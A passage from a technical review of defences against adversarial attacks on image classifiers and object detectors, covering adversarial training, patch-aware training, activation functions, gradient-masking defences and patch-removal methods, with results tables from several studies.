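| Adversarially trained | one tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| Adversarially trained | zero (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |

The frozen backbone is not trained on detection images, yet the detector has nearly all of the robustness, so most of it must come from training on ImageNet. Training on VOC at the full learning rate destroys almost all of the advantage. Much longer training from an ordinary backbone did not close the gap.

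Li and colleagues suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so a network has to suppress it early. They tested this by splitting a ResNet-50 into two halves with about the same number of parameters and adversarially training one half while freezing the other. Under PGD at ε = 4, the network with a trained early half classified 38.6% of images correctly, compared with 9.9% for the one with a trained later half. Training the early half also gave better clean accuracy, 80.6% against 76.2%. The experiment supports the explanation, though it used a classifier with 100 classes, not a detector.

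### Other detectors, and small objects

The recipe also works on COCO, which has more classes and more cluttered scenes. Li and colleagues used half the budget there, ε = 4. Each cell gives AP50 on clean images, then under the class attack:

| Detector | Ordinary training | Adversarial, ordinary ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ResNet-50 | Adversarial, robust ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2, 0.1 | 41.2, 18.6 | 49.3, 25.5 | 55.4, 32.4 |
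| FCOS | 60.9, 1.4 | 35.6, 17.7 | 46.6, 25.2 | 53.8, 31.7 |
| DN-DETR | 61.9, 0.2 | 44.8, 18.4 | 49.1, 27.7 | 52.0, 32.0 |

The three detectors find boxes in very different ways, but with the same robust backbone their scores under attack are within 2.5 points of each other. ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional backbone of about the same size as ResNet-50, adds 4 to 7 points. Part of this gain may come from ConvNeXt-T being a better backbone in general, since the clean scores rise too.

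A cleaner comparison uses two ConvNeXt-T models from different ImageNet training runs, with robust accuracies of 44.4% and 48.8% on ImageNet. Faster R-CNN scored 29.8 under attack with the first and 32.4 with the second, so better adversarial training on classification also makes the detector more robust.

Li and colleagues then moved computation from the detection head to the backbone by adding three blocks to ConvNeXt-T and narrowing the head of Faster R-CNN. AP50 under attack rose slightly, from 32.4 to 33.3, and clean AP50 rose from 55.4 to 56.5. The modified detector needed 19% fewer calculations and ran at about the same speed.

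Small objects remain a serious weakness. COCO counts an object as small if it covers less than 32 by 32 pixels, which might be a pedestrian far from the camera. On COCO's stricter AP scale, Faster R-CNN with the robust ResNet-50 scored as follows:

| Object size | Clean | Class attack | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 15.0 | 5.6 | 37% |
| Medium | 32.4 | 14.9 | 46% |
| Large | 40.7 | 22.2 | 55% |

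Li and colleagues conclude that robustness at each object size follows clean accuracy at that size. That explains some of the gap, but small objects also lose a larger share of their already low clean score. Adversarial training lowers the score for small objects in clean images by nine points from the 24.3 of an ordinary Faster R-CNN. Even with ConvNeXt-T, the score for small objects under attack is only 7.4.

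### "Free" training

Adversarial training with ten-step PGD takes eleven forward and backward passes per weight update, ten to compute the perturbation and one to compute the gradient for the weights. "Free" adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues introduced for classifiers in 2019, avoids the extra passes by using each backward pass to compute the gradients for both the pixels and the weights. It updates the perturbation and the weights together, then runs the same batch again with the new perturbation.

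Li and colleagues run each batch four times in a row and go through the dataset 6 times instead of 24, so each image still gets 24 passes. Ten-step PGD training would need 24 × 11 = 264 passes per image. Chen and colleagues had already used the same idea in a fast version of CWAT.

Free training produces cruder perturbations than ten-step PGD training because each batch gets only four updates and the weights change between them, but the resulting detector is about as robust. With the robust backbone, Faster R-CNN scored 32.2 under the class attack after free training and 32.4 after PGD training. Its clean scores were 69.7 and 68.9, respectively. The comparison excludes the time needed to train the backbone. Adversarial training on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary training, but developers can download backbones that others have trained.

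### The price in clean accuracy

The best VOC result costs Faster R-CNN 10.7 points of AP50 on clean images. Whether this is worth paying depends on how often attacks occur. If AP50 behaved like a simple average over images, the adversarially trained detector would do better overall once a share p of the images was under attack, where

32.1p = 10.7(1 − p)

The left side is the gain on attacked images (32.2 − 0.1) and the right side is the loss on clean ones. They balance at p = 0.25, when a quarter of the images are attacked. With the robust ResNet-50 on COCO, the break-even share is about a third. Few cameras face attacks in a quarter of their frames, so an operator who cares only about average accuracy is better off with the ordinary detector. A security operator may prefer the robust one, because an intruder needs the detector to fail only during the break-in.

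The number of repeats in free training changes the balance:

| Repeats per batch | Clean | Class attack |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 |
| 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 |

With two repeats, the detector loses only 4.7 points on clean images, and the break-even share falls to about 16%. Six repeats are worse than four on both measures.

### Training on images attacked in advance

Winter and colleagues report much higher scores. They took a YOLOv3 trained on COCO and trained it further on VOC images that they had attacked beforehand with CAA, EBAD, OSFD or Phantom Sponges. The table gives mAP at an overlap threshold of 0.5, with the budget ε after the names of CAA and EBAD:

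| Further training on | Clean | CAA 30 | EBAD 50 | OSFD | Phantom Sponges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.8 | 6.0 | 18.1 | 6.6 | 63.7 |
| Clean images | 75.8 | 17.1 | 28.1 | 8.3 | 63.9 |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 | 66.3 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 66.8 |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 | 66.8 | 66.0 | 49.4 | 64.7 |
| OSFD | 73.5 | 65.1 | 53.5 | 69.1 | 65.4 |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 | 35.4 | 36.2 | 27.3 | 73.0 |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 64.8 | 68.9 | 67.4 |

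The detector trained on OSFD images keeps 69.1 mAP against OSFD and loses only 2.3 points on clean images. Li and colleagues' figure is far lower, at 32.2, but the two tests probably measure different threats.

Winter and colleagues do not say explicitly whether they recomputed the test attacks on each retrained detector, but their scores suggest that they reused the same attacked images. The detector trained on EBAD images at ε = 50 scored 68.7 on clean images and 70.0 on images attacked with EBAD at ε = 10. An attack computed on that detector would be very unlikely to raise its score. Further training on clean images alone also raised the score against EBAD at ε = 10 from 22.0 to 48.7. Winter and colleagues attribute this to the closer match between the training and test photographs, but a perturbation computed on the old weights would also lose some of its effect when the weights change.

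If the images were fixed, the study measures how well the attack transfers from the original detector to its retrained version. The attacker would have the public YOLOv3 weights but not the operator's privately trained version. This is realistic, but such an attacker is much weaker than the white-box attacker in Li and colleagues' tests. The 69.1 does not measure how the retrained detector would perform against OSFD images computed on its own weights.

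The comparison between training sets is still useful for that weaker threat, although protection carried over unevenly from one attack to another. Training on OSFD images helped against every other attack except Phantom Sponges, where the gain was under two points. Training on CAA or EBAD left the detector scoring around 50 against OSFD. Training on Phantom Sponges gave the least general protection, as one would expect, because that attack adds the same pattern to every image.

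Mixing OSFD with EBAD, which aims for particular wrong labels, reduced the largest gap in robustness. On YOLOv3, replacing a quarter of the OSFD images with EBAD images raised mAP against EBAD at ε = 50 from 53.5 to 64.8, but lowered it by 0.5 points on clean images and 0.2 against OSFD. Faster R-CNN improved similarly, from 51.5 to 62.1. Mixing OSFD with CAA, whose goal is similar to EBAD's, gave a smaller gain, to 58.4 on YOLOv3.

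Winter and colleagues also tried replacing some of the attacked training images with clean ones, and recommend against it. When a quarter of the training images were attacked, the detector trained on CAA gained 2 points on clean images, but its score against OSFD fell from 53.0 to 23.0. The detector trained on OSFD lost much less against that attack, falling from 69.1 to 64.1, while its clean mAP rose from 73.5 to 74.1. With half the images attacked, however, its clean mAP was 71.8, lower than when all were attacked, so differences of a point or two between these detectors may be chance.

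Both detectors in this study are old designs, and the backbones that Li and colleagues trained have fewer than 35 million parameters. Neither study trained a detector as large as DINO with Swin-L.

### From pixel noise to patches and clothing

Training at ε = 4 prepares a detector for faint changes across the whole image. A printed patch makes strong changes in one place, so the protection may not carry over. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does and proposed a training method that combines both kinds of change. Two of its authors had also worked on the backbone recipe.

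PBCAT starts from the robust backbone and uses free training. For each object, it has a 50% chance of adding a patch, in these steps:

1. Choose a random position near the centre of the object's box. With a fixed position, the detector could learn to locate the object from the patch.
2. Mark out a square whose side is about 28% of the box's diagonal, and divide it into 8 by 8 smaller squares.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss and keep the 32 small squares where it is largest.
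4. Change the pixels in those squares by up to 64 levels, and all pixels in the image by up to 4 more.

For a box of 90 by 120 pixels, the diagonal is 150 pixels, the large square is about 42 pixels wide, and the parts that PBCAT keeps cover about 8% of the box.

The tests used three attacks that hide people. One is the patch that Thys and colleagues designed for people to hold in front of them. AdvTexture covers clothing with a repeating pattern, and AdvCaT makes a similar pattern look like camouflage. The researchers computed each attack on the defended detector and applied it digitally. They tested the patch on real photographs and the clothing on a rendered person in front of photographed backgrounds. "Noise" is the recipe of Li, Chen and Hu, and the scores are AP50 for people:

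| Detector | Training | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Ordinary | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| | Noise | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| | PBCAT | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| FCOS | Ordinary | 53.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | Noise | 29.9 | 30.1 | 17.7 |
| | PBCAT | 58.0 | 55.1 | 26.0 |
| DN-DETR | Ordinary | 2.4 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| | Noise | 23.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| | PBCAT | 56.3 | 16.8 | 56.8 |

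Training against pixel noise also protects Faster R-CNN from patches and clothing, but it does not reliably protect other detectors. It made FCOS much more vulnerable to the patch and gave DN-DETR no protection from either kind of clothing. PBCAT had the highest score in every column for all three detectors, though scores of 16.8 and 26.0 would still leave most people in such clothing undetected or poorly ranked.

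PBCAT did little harm to detection on clean images in these test sets. Faster R-CNN scored 95.4 on the clean photographs after PBCAT, compared with 96.2 after ordinary training, and its score on the rendered scenes rose from 86.4 to 92.5. However, large, clearly visible people are easy to detect, and the loss could be greater on a benchmark like COCO.

Training Faster R-CNN on patches alone, without the faint noise or the selection of small squares, did not protect it. It scored 35.4 against the patch, slightly below the undefended detector, and under 2 against both kinds of clothing. Adding the noise raised the three scores to 72.8, 24.9 and 19.5. Larger training patches did not solve the problem. Li, Zhu and colleagues suspect that a large, strong patch leaves too little of the object visible for the detector to learn from.

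The last gain, from selecting squares by gradient, is large but sensitive to the settings. Against AdvTexture, the chosen version scored about 60 (reported as 60.2 in the paper's main comparison and 63.3 in two others). Selecting half of the squares at random scored 14.2, and treating every pixel as its own square scored 20.4. The same settings may therefore not work as well against a new clothing pattern.

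In a physical test, the researchers ran their detector on four videos of people wearing clothing made by the designers of AdvTexture and AdvCaT. The ordinary Faster R-CNN often missed these people, while the PBCAT version detected them in most frames. Because the clothing was made before the defence, the test shows protection against existing patterns. It does not cover an attacker who has the PBCAT model and uses it to compute and print a new pattern, as Bayer and colleagues did digitally for their retrained YOLOv10 detectors.

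## Does changing the activation function make a network more robust?

Replacing a network's activation function takes a line or two of code and barely slows the network down, whereas adversarial training changes the whole training procedure. In adversarially trained networks, replacing ReLU with a smoother function has raised accuracy under attack by up to nine percentage points on ImageNet, but on small images it usually adds a few points at most and sometimes lowers accuracy. Several activation functions seemed to make networks robust even without adversarial training, but the best-known ones only hid the gradient, and attackers found ways around them.

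### ReLU's corner at zero

ReLU outputs zero for negative inputs, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. If a unit's input is −0.01, the gradient through that unit is zero, even though raising the input by 0.02 would make its output positive. An attacker who takes one large step based on this gradient doesn't account for that change.

Smooth activation functions replace ReLU's sharp corner at zero with a curve. Softplus is ln(1 + eˣ). SiLU multiplies x by 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), and GELU multiplies it by the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. A steeper softplus, ln(1 + e¹⁰ˣ)/10, is never more than 0.07 away from ReLU, but between −0.01 and 0.01 its slope rises only from 0.475 to 0.525, while ReLU's jumps from 0 to 1.

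Adversarial training uses gradients twice, first to compute the adversarial examples and then to update the weights. Xie, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *Smooth Adversarial Training*, tested how ReLU's jump affects each use. They trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet with a one-step attack at ε = 4. The network always used ReLU to compute its outputs, but in some runs they replaced ReLU's slope with that of the steep softplus when computing gradients. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under 200-step PGD:

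| Where training used the softplus slope | Clean | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| Computing adversarial examples | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| Updating weights | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| Both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Both uses benefit from the smoother slope. After training, all four networks are ordinary ReLU networks, so the attacker faces the same kind of function each time, and gradient masking is unlikely to explain the gain.

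Using smooth functions to compute the outputs as well increased the gain. Accuracy under attack was 38.7% with the steep softplus and 42.3% with SiLU, whose clean accuracy was 69.7%. A ReLU network three times as deep reached only 39.4% under attack.

SiLU also differs from ReLU in giving small negative outputs for negative inputs. To rule this out as the cause of its robustness, Xie and colleagues designed a smooth function that is zero for all negative inputs, and it still reached 40.3% accuracy under attack. They also tested ELU, which has a parameter that sets the size of the jump in slope. Accuracy under attack fell from 41.1% with no jump to 33.2% when the slope jumped from 2 to 1 at zero, about the same as with ReLU. A version of ELU that stays smooth at every setting lost at most 0.5 points over the same range.

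These figures come from PGD alone, so a stronger attack might lower them, but they show no obvious sign of gradient masking. The SiLU network's accuracy fell steadily from 48.7% under 5 attack steps to 42.3% under 200, and to zero when ε was 16. The size of the gain may depend on the use of a one-step attack in training, since a misleading gradient does the most harm when the attack takes only one step.

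### How much curvature is best?

Results on CIFAR-10 are less consistent. Xie and colleagues found that, compared with ReLU, softplus raised accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.3 points and GELU by 0.7, but SiLU and ELU lowered it. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports gains for SiLU of 0.8 points without extra training data and 1.1 with it. The ranking of the other functions changed between the two settings, and the paper concludes that ReLU is still a good choice.

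Part of the explanation may be overfitting. In long adversarial training, a network keeps improving on its training images while its accuracy on attacked test images falls. Singla, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, linked this to the activation function's curvature, meaning the largest value of its second derivative. SiLU's curvature is 0.5, while ReLU's is infinite because of the corner. They trained ResNet-18 networks with ten-step PGD at ε = 8 and measured accuracy under a 20-step attack:

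| Dataset | Activation | Training images, end of training | Test images, end of training | Test images, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 82.5% | 49.3% | 51.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | SiLU | 56.2% | 48.9% | 49.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | ReLU | 79.9% | 18.8% | 25.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SiLU | 37.8% | 24.3% | 25.8% |

SiLU greatly reduces the gap between scores on training and test images, but mostly by lowering the training score. On CIFAR-100 it is 5.5 points ahead of ReLU at the end of training, but a ReLU network does just as well if the developer stops training at the right time. Singla and colleagues found that leaky ReLU, which has a small slope for negative inputs, also prevents overfitting if the difference between its two slopes is small enough, so this effect doesn't require a smooth function.

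Low curvature has a cost, because a function that bends too gently is almost linear and limits what the network can learn. Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness*, let training choose the shape. Their function, PSSiLU, is

x · (s(αx) − β) / (1 − β)

where s is the logistic function, α sets the curvature near zero and β makes the output positive for strongly negative inputs. With α = 1 and β = 0.3, an input of −5 gives an output of about 2.1. All units share the same α and β, so the network has only two extra parameters. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for a Wide ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and six million synthetic images:

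| Activation | Curvature | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Softplus | 0.25 | 49.1% |
| SiLU | 0.5 | 55.1% |
| ReLU | infinite | 59.3% |
| SiLU with learned curvature | learned | 60.4% |
| Softplus with learned curvature | learned | 60.9% |
| PSSiLU | learned | 62.0% |

The two fixed smooth functions did worse than ReLU, while all three learned ones did better. But *Robust Principles* (2023) found the opposite on a ResNet-50, where SiLU and GELU clearly beat ReLU and the learned versions of SiLU did worse than plain SiLU.

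In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (March 2026) adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three related activation functions, each at 50 curvature settings. Accuracy under AutoAttack rose with curvature, peaked between 4 and 10, and then fell. Up to a curvature of about 15, the choice of function made little difference to accuracy at a given curvature. The SiLU-like function x/(1 + e^(−αx)) has a curvature of α/2, so its best α is between 8 and 20, whereas plain SiLU has α = 1.

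The same range was best for a wider network, for CIFAR-100 and for three methods of adversarial training. Yu and colleagues trained only one network per setting, so small differences between neighbouring settings may be due to chance. They attribute the decline at high curvature to the loss becoming more sensitive to small changes in the weights, which tends to go with worse results on new images.

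This range fits Dai and colleagues' table, where plain softplus and SiLU fall well below it. It doesn't fit the ImageNet results, where SiLU (curvature 0.5) beat the steep softplus (curvature 2.5) by 3.6 points. The best curvature therefore probably depends on the dataset and the strength of the training attack.

*RCR-AF* (2025) introduces an activation function that is smooth like GELU and, like ReLU, never decreases. It reports that, after adversarial training, networks using this function are more accurate under AutoAttack than those using ReLU, GELU or SiLU. AutoAttack is not an adaptive attack, but this matters less here than for the defences below, because a smooth function leaves the attacker a usable gradient.

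### Dropping units at random

Stochastic activation pruning (SAP) adds randomness to an already trained network, as Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) describe in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*. It draws units from each layer with replacement, with probability proportional to the size of their output. It then sets the units it never drew to zero and scales up the rest to compensate.

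Suppose a layer has four units with outputs 4, 3, 2 and 1, and SAP makes four draws. The largest unit has a 40% chance of being picked in each draw, so it survives with probability 1 − 0.6⁴ = 87%. The smallest survives with probability 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34%, and if it does, its output is scaled up to 1/0.34 ≈ 2.9. Each unit's average output over many runs is unchanged, but the gradient differs from run to run.

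Dhillon and colleagues averaged the gradient over several runs when they tested SAP, but relied mainly on single-step FGSM. Athalye and colleagues used a multi-step attack, averaging ten gradients at each step, and reported that SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0% at a budget of about 8.

That result was wrong, although the conclusion was right. The original SAP averages the network's outputs over many runs before choosing a label. Athalye and colleagues attacked a copy that left out this step. To keep the copy's accuracy on clean images at about 83%, they had to double the number of draws, which weakened the defence. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, found that the 2018 attack fails against a correct copy. Even after 10,000 steps, it produced the attacker's chosen wrong label on fewer than half of the images.

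Dhillon and Carlini then tried adversarial examples computed on the same network without SAP, and these succeeded 70% of the time. This symptom of gradient masking suggested a better attack. They kept the random dropping when computing the network's output but left it out when computing the gradient, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%. Carlini, who had written the faulty copy, and Dhillon, SAP's first author, found the error only because the code for both papers was public.

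### Keeping only the largest outputs

*Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces ReLU with *k-winners-take-all* (k-WTA), which keeps the k largest outputs of a whole layer and sets the others to zero. This can make the network's output jump when the input changes only slightly. In the paper's most robust version, k is a tenth of the number of units in the layer.

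For example, if a layer computes 3.00, 2.01, 2.00 and 1.00 and k is 2, the activation function keeps the first two values and sets the others to zero. If the next layer adds the first two units and subtracts the third, the result is 5.01. Raising the third unit by 0.02 makes it replace the second, and the result drops to 3.00 − 2.02 = 0.98. The gradient at the original point doesn't reflect this drop, because the third unit's output is zero there and stays zero for very small changes. A deep network has such jumps in every layer, so even a tiny perturbation is likely to cross one.

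Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that k-WTA was meant to destroy the gradient. They argued that, unlike earlier defences of this kind, it could not be attacked through a smooth approximation, because the errors would build up from layer to layer. The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8. The last column shows what Tramèr and colleagues found when they attacked the released k-WTA networks:

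| Activation and training | Clean | PGD | DeepFool | Worst of five attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary | 92.9% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.0% | not run |
| k-WTA, ordinary | 89.3% | 13.3% | 55.6% | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial | 83.5% | 46.3% | 46.8% | 43.6% | not run |
| k-WTA, adversarial | 78.9% | 51.4% | 70.4% | 50.7% | 0.16% |

Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps instead of the 20 to 40 in the original tests. The loss fluctuated without rising reliably, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. When they plotted the class scores around an image, they saw short plateaus separated by jumps. A change of less than 0.1% of the pixel range was enough to move from one plateau to the next, so the gradient at any point describes only the plateau around that point.

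Their adaptive attack therefore averages the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each of 100 steps. This takes about two million gradient computations per image but needs no smooth approximation of k-WTA. Athalye and colleagues point out that making adversarial examples slower to compute does not make a defence more robust, so the amount of computation this attack needs is not evidence that k-WTA is robust.

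The more important failure is that the adversarially trained k-WTA network's accuracy fell to almost zero, although adversarial training does protect a ReLU network. This is probably because the attack used during training also depended on the broken gradients, so the k-WTA network was rarely trained on strong adversarial examples.

### Why DeepFool fails on a saturated unit

k-WTA looked especially robust against DeepFool, which left 55.6% accuracy on a network that PGD reduced to 13.3%. One reason, as Tramèr and colleagues note, is that DeepFool minimises the ℓ2 norm, while the test limited the ℓ∞ norm. Another is that DeepFool chooses its step by dividing the score by the length of the gradient. This can go badly wrong with a *saturating* function, which flattens out for large inputs.

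Suppose a classifier has the score f(x) = x and labels an input "person" when the score is positive, so the boundary is at x = 0. At x = 3, the score is 3 and the slope is 1. DeepFool divides the score by the slope to get a step of 3/1 = 3, which is exactly the distance to the boundary.

Now pass the score through tanh, which squeezes it between −1 and 1. The sign of the score is the same for every input, so every label and the boundary stay where they were. At x = 3, though, the score is 0.995 and the slope only 0.0099. DeepFool's step becomes

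f/|f′| = 0.995/0.0099 ≈ 101

DeepFool lands near x = −98, where the label has changed, and stops. Its estimate of the distance to the boundary is about 34 times too large. With tanh(10x), ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds the score to 1 and the slope to 0, so DeepFool divides by zero.

An attack that uses only the gradient's sign still moves the input in the right direction under tanh(x), because a small slope has the same sign as a large one. If rounding makes the slope exactly zero, the attacker can differentiate the score before tanh is applied. Searching back along DeepFool's perturbation also recovers the true distance here, because this example has only one dimension. In an image with thousands of pixels, a hidden gradient can also make the direction wrong, and shortening the perturbation can't correct that.

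### Capping or monitoring strong activations

Some defences against patches also change activations, for a different reason. A patch covers a small part of the image but has to outweigh everything else, so it often produces unusually strong features. *Feature-norm clipping* limits the length of the feature vector v at each position of the backbone's grid to a cap c:

v′ = v · min(1, c/‖v‖)

A cap of 10 on vector length shrinks (30, 40), whose length is 50, to (6, 8) and leaves (3, 4), whose length is 5, unchanged. Suppose a classifier averages features over 100 positions and a patch covers four of them. If the patch features have length 50 and the others length 5, the patch can add up to 200 to the length of the sum, and the other features up to 480. The cap reduces the patch's maximum contribution to 40.

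The cap offers less protection in a detector, where the score of a box depends mainly on features in and around it. A patch on someone's chest affects many of the features the detector uses to find that person. The cap also does not restrict the direction of each feature vector. An attacker who includes the cap in the gradient computation can look for a patch whose feature vectors point in the wrong direction without being unusually long.

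*Over-activation analysis* monitors activations instead of limiting all of them. The defender records how strong activations normally are on clean images, then masks regions where they are far above that level. For example, if a layer's activations average 2 with a standard deviation of 1, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 5. The attacker can add a penalty for activations above 5 to the loss when computing the patch. A useful test therefore measures how much damage a patch can still do when it is also designed to stay within the threshold, which can't be measured with an old patch or a new one that ignores the threshold.

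### Detectors that already use smooth functions

Many recent YOLO detectors, including YOLOv5 and YOLOX, already use SiLU, and the Swin backbone in DINO uses GELU. This has not made them robust. YOLOX lost most of its mAP to OSFD perturbations computed on YOLOv3, which uses leaky ReLU, and DINO's mAP fell almost to zero when the attacker had access to its gradients.

These results are what we would expect from the classifier studies. Dai and colleagues found that the shape of the activation function affected how well ordinarily trained networks withstood weak attacks, but they expected no robustness against strong attacks. *Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tested models that rate image quality and likewise found that smooth functions gave little protection on their own but sometimes strengthened training-based defences.

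Smoothness may even help the attacker. When Xie and colleagues ran a single-step attack on a normally trained ResNet-50, accuracy fell to 16.9% when the attack used ReLU's own slope and to 12.9% when it used the softplus slope. The difference hardly matters for attacks with many steps, since undefended detectors score close to zero either way.

It is still unclear how the activation function affects the robustness of adversarially trained detectors. Li and colleagues got more robust detectors with a ConvNeXt-T backbone, which uses GELU, than with a ResNet-50, which uses ReLU. But ConvNeXt-T also has larger filters and fewer activation layers, so we can't tell whether GELU caused the gain.

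A direct test would adversarially train two ResNet-50 backbones on ImageNet in the same way, one with ReLU and one with SiLU, and build the same detector on each. No such test seems to have been published. SiLU might make the detector more robust, because most of a detector's robustness comes from its backbone's training on ImageNet. In the earlier comparison of two ConvNeXt-T backbones, each point of robust accuracy on ImageNet went with about 0.6 points of AP50 under attack. If SiLU's 9.3-point gain on ImageNet carried over at the same rate, it would add five to six points of AP50 under attack. This is a rough guess, since the ImageNet gain came from one-step training and a weaker test than AutoAttack.

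## Can images be cleaned, patches removed or robustness proved?

Adversarial training and new activation functions require retraining the detector. An operator who has bought a finished detector can instead clean each image before detection, find and cover patches, or run the detector many times in a way that makes it possible to prove robustness. Cleaning has shown little benefit for detectors so far. The best patch removers raise the average AP50 for people with patches from 31 to about 76, but some fail when the attacker plans for them. Proofs hold against every attacker within stated limits, but when the patch is on the object itself, they cover at most about a quarter of objects.

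### Cleaning or flagging the image

JPEG compression is one of the simplest ways to clean an image. It splits the image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, rewrites each block as a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. If a pattern has strength 13 and the step is 10, JPEG rounds the strength to 10. Compression removes a perturbation that raises the strength to 14, because 14 also rounds to 10. But if the attacker raises it to 16, JPEG rounds it to 20, turning a change of 3 into a change of 10.

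*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) compared its own defence with JPEG compression and two kinds of smoothing. Because rounding masks the gradient, it attacked these three with a workaround published by Athalye and colleagues in 2018.

A denoising autoencoder is a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, ideally without the perturbation. Song, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, placed a small one in front of YOLOv5 and tested it on 999 vehicle images from COCO:

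| Images | mAP | AP50 | AP75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 28.9 | 48.6 | 30.0 |
| Attacked | 16.4 | 27.8 | 16.8 |
| Attacked, then cleaned | 17.0 | 30.8 | 16.0 |

The autoencoder recovered 0.6 of the 12.5 points of mAP that the attack had removed. AP75, which requires an IoU of at least 0.75, fell slightly, probably because the rebuilt images had lost fine detail. The network's design and training may explain the poor result. Its "compressed" image has 1.28 million values (200 × 200 × 32), while the input has only 480,000, so the network can learn to copy the image along with the perturbation. Song and colleagues also trained it only on clean images, so it was not trained to remove perturbations.

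The test was also easy. The attack added a computer-generated texture, Perlin noise, without using YOLOv5's gradients, and Song and colleagues did not test an attacker who knows about the autoencoder. They also claim that transformations that are random or have no gradient are hard to circumvent, which the 2018 attacks had already disproved.

Purification with a diffusion model cleans images more powerfully. The model learns to turn noise into realistic pictures in many small steps. The defender adds enough random noise to mask the perturbation, then uses the model to remove the noise. This produces a new picture that resembles the old one, so a distant pedestrian who covers only a few pixels may come out changed. An attacker can average the gradient over several runs, as with other random defences.

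Other defences leave the image unchanged and flag suspected attacks. LiBRe (2021) replaces the fixed weights in a network's last few layers with a probability distribution, runs the network with several draws from it, and flags inputs for which the outputs differ widely. An attacker who knows this can add a measure of that variation to the loss and look for a perturbation that keeps the variation low.

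SCEME (2020) flags objects that don't fit the rest of the scene, such as a stop sign on a kitchen table. It is suited to detecting attacks that change one label and leave the rest unchanged. CAA, the transfer attack that adds helper objects, already changes the other objects to match the wrong label, so it would be a natural way to attack a context check.

### Finding and covering a patch

A printed patch is too strong for mild cleaning to remove, but it occupies one region, so a defender can try to find and paint over it. Segment and Complete (SAC) does this in two stages. A small segmentation network first marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch. Liu and colleagues trained this network on 55,000 attacked images and then on patches computed to fool it.

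The second stage fills in the shape. If the patch is a square of known size, SAC covers every square of that size that differs from the marked pixels by no more than a set tolerance. For example, if the network misses 1,500 of the 10,000 pixels in a 100-by-100 patch and wrongly marks 300 others, the error is 18%. With a tolerance of 20%, the true square is within the limit, so SAC is certain to cover the whole patch. When the size is unknown, SAC tries several sizes, starting with a low tolerance and raising it until some square fits. If none fits at the maximum tolerance, SAC treats the image as having no patch.

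This guarantee depends on the segmentation network being nearly right, which nobody has proved. If an attacker makes the network miss half the patch, the guarantee no longer applies. On COCO, SAC raised Faster R-CNN's AP50 under attacks with 100-by-100-pixel patches from 14.4 to 45.0 and left its AP50 on clean images at 49.0. On photographs of printed patches, SAC cut the rate of successful targeted attacks from 8.0% to 2.2%, though most of those attacks failed even without it.

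Jedi looks for high *entropy*, a measure of how varied the pixel values in a small window are:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of pixels with value i. A plain wall has an entropy of 0, and a window with 16 equally common values has an entropy of 4. Computed patches tend to score high, but so can leaves or a busy shirt.

PAD uses Segment Anything, a large general-purpose segmentation model, and searches for regions whose content does not match their surroundings. NAPGuard is a separate detector that draws boxes around patches, with special training for "naturalistic" patches made to look like ordinary pictures. NutNet and DIFFender use generative models of ordinary images, a diffusion model in DIFFender's case, to locate regions that look out of place.

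### Nine defences on the same patches

The designers of these defences had tested them on different patches and detectors. In August 2025, Zheng, Sun and colleagues compared nine of the defences under the same conditions in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They computed 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 detectors, then pasted these onto test photographs to make APDE, a dataset of 94,000 images. They computed the patches with full access to the detectors but without taking the defences into account.

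The table gives AP50 for people. The last column is the lowest score for any combination of detector and attack:

| Defence | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | not given |
| NutNet | 76.5 | 55.8 |
| PAD | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS (smooths areas with sharp pixel changes) | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| Ad-YOLO (adds a "patch" class to the detector) | 63.1 | 26.6 |
| SAC | 60.9 | 20.6 |
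| Jedi | 58.9 | 19.0 |
| Zmask (over-activation analysis) | 56.7 | 6.4 |
| DIFFender | 56.2 | 12.0 |

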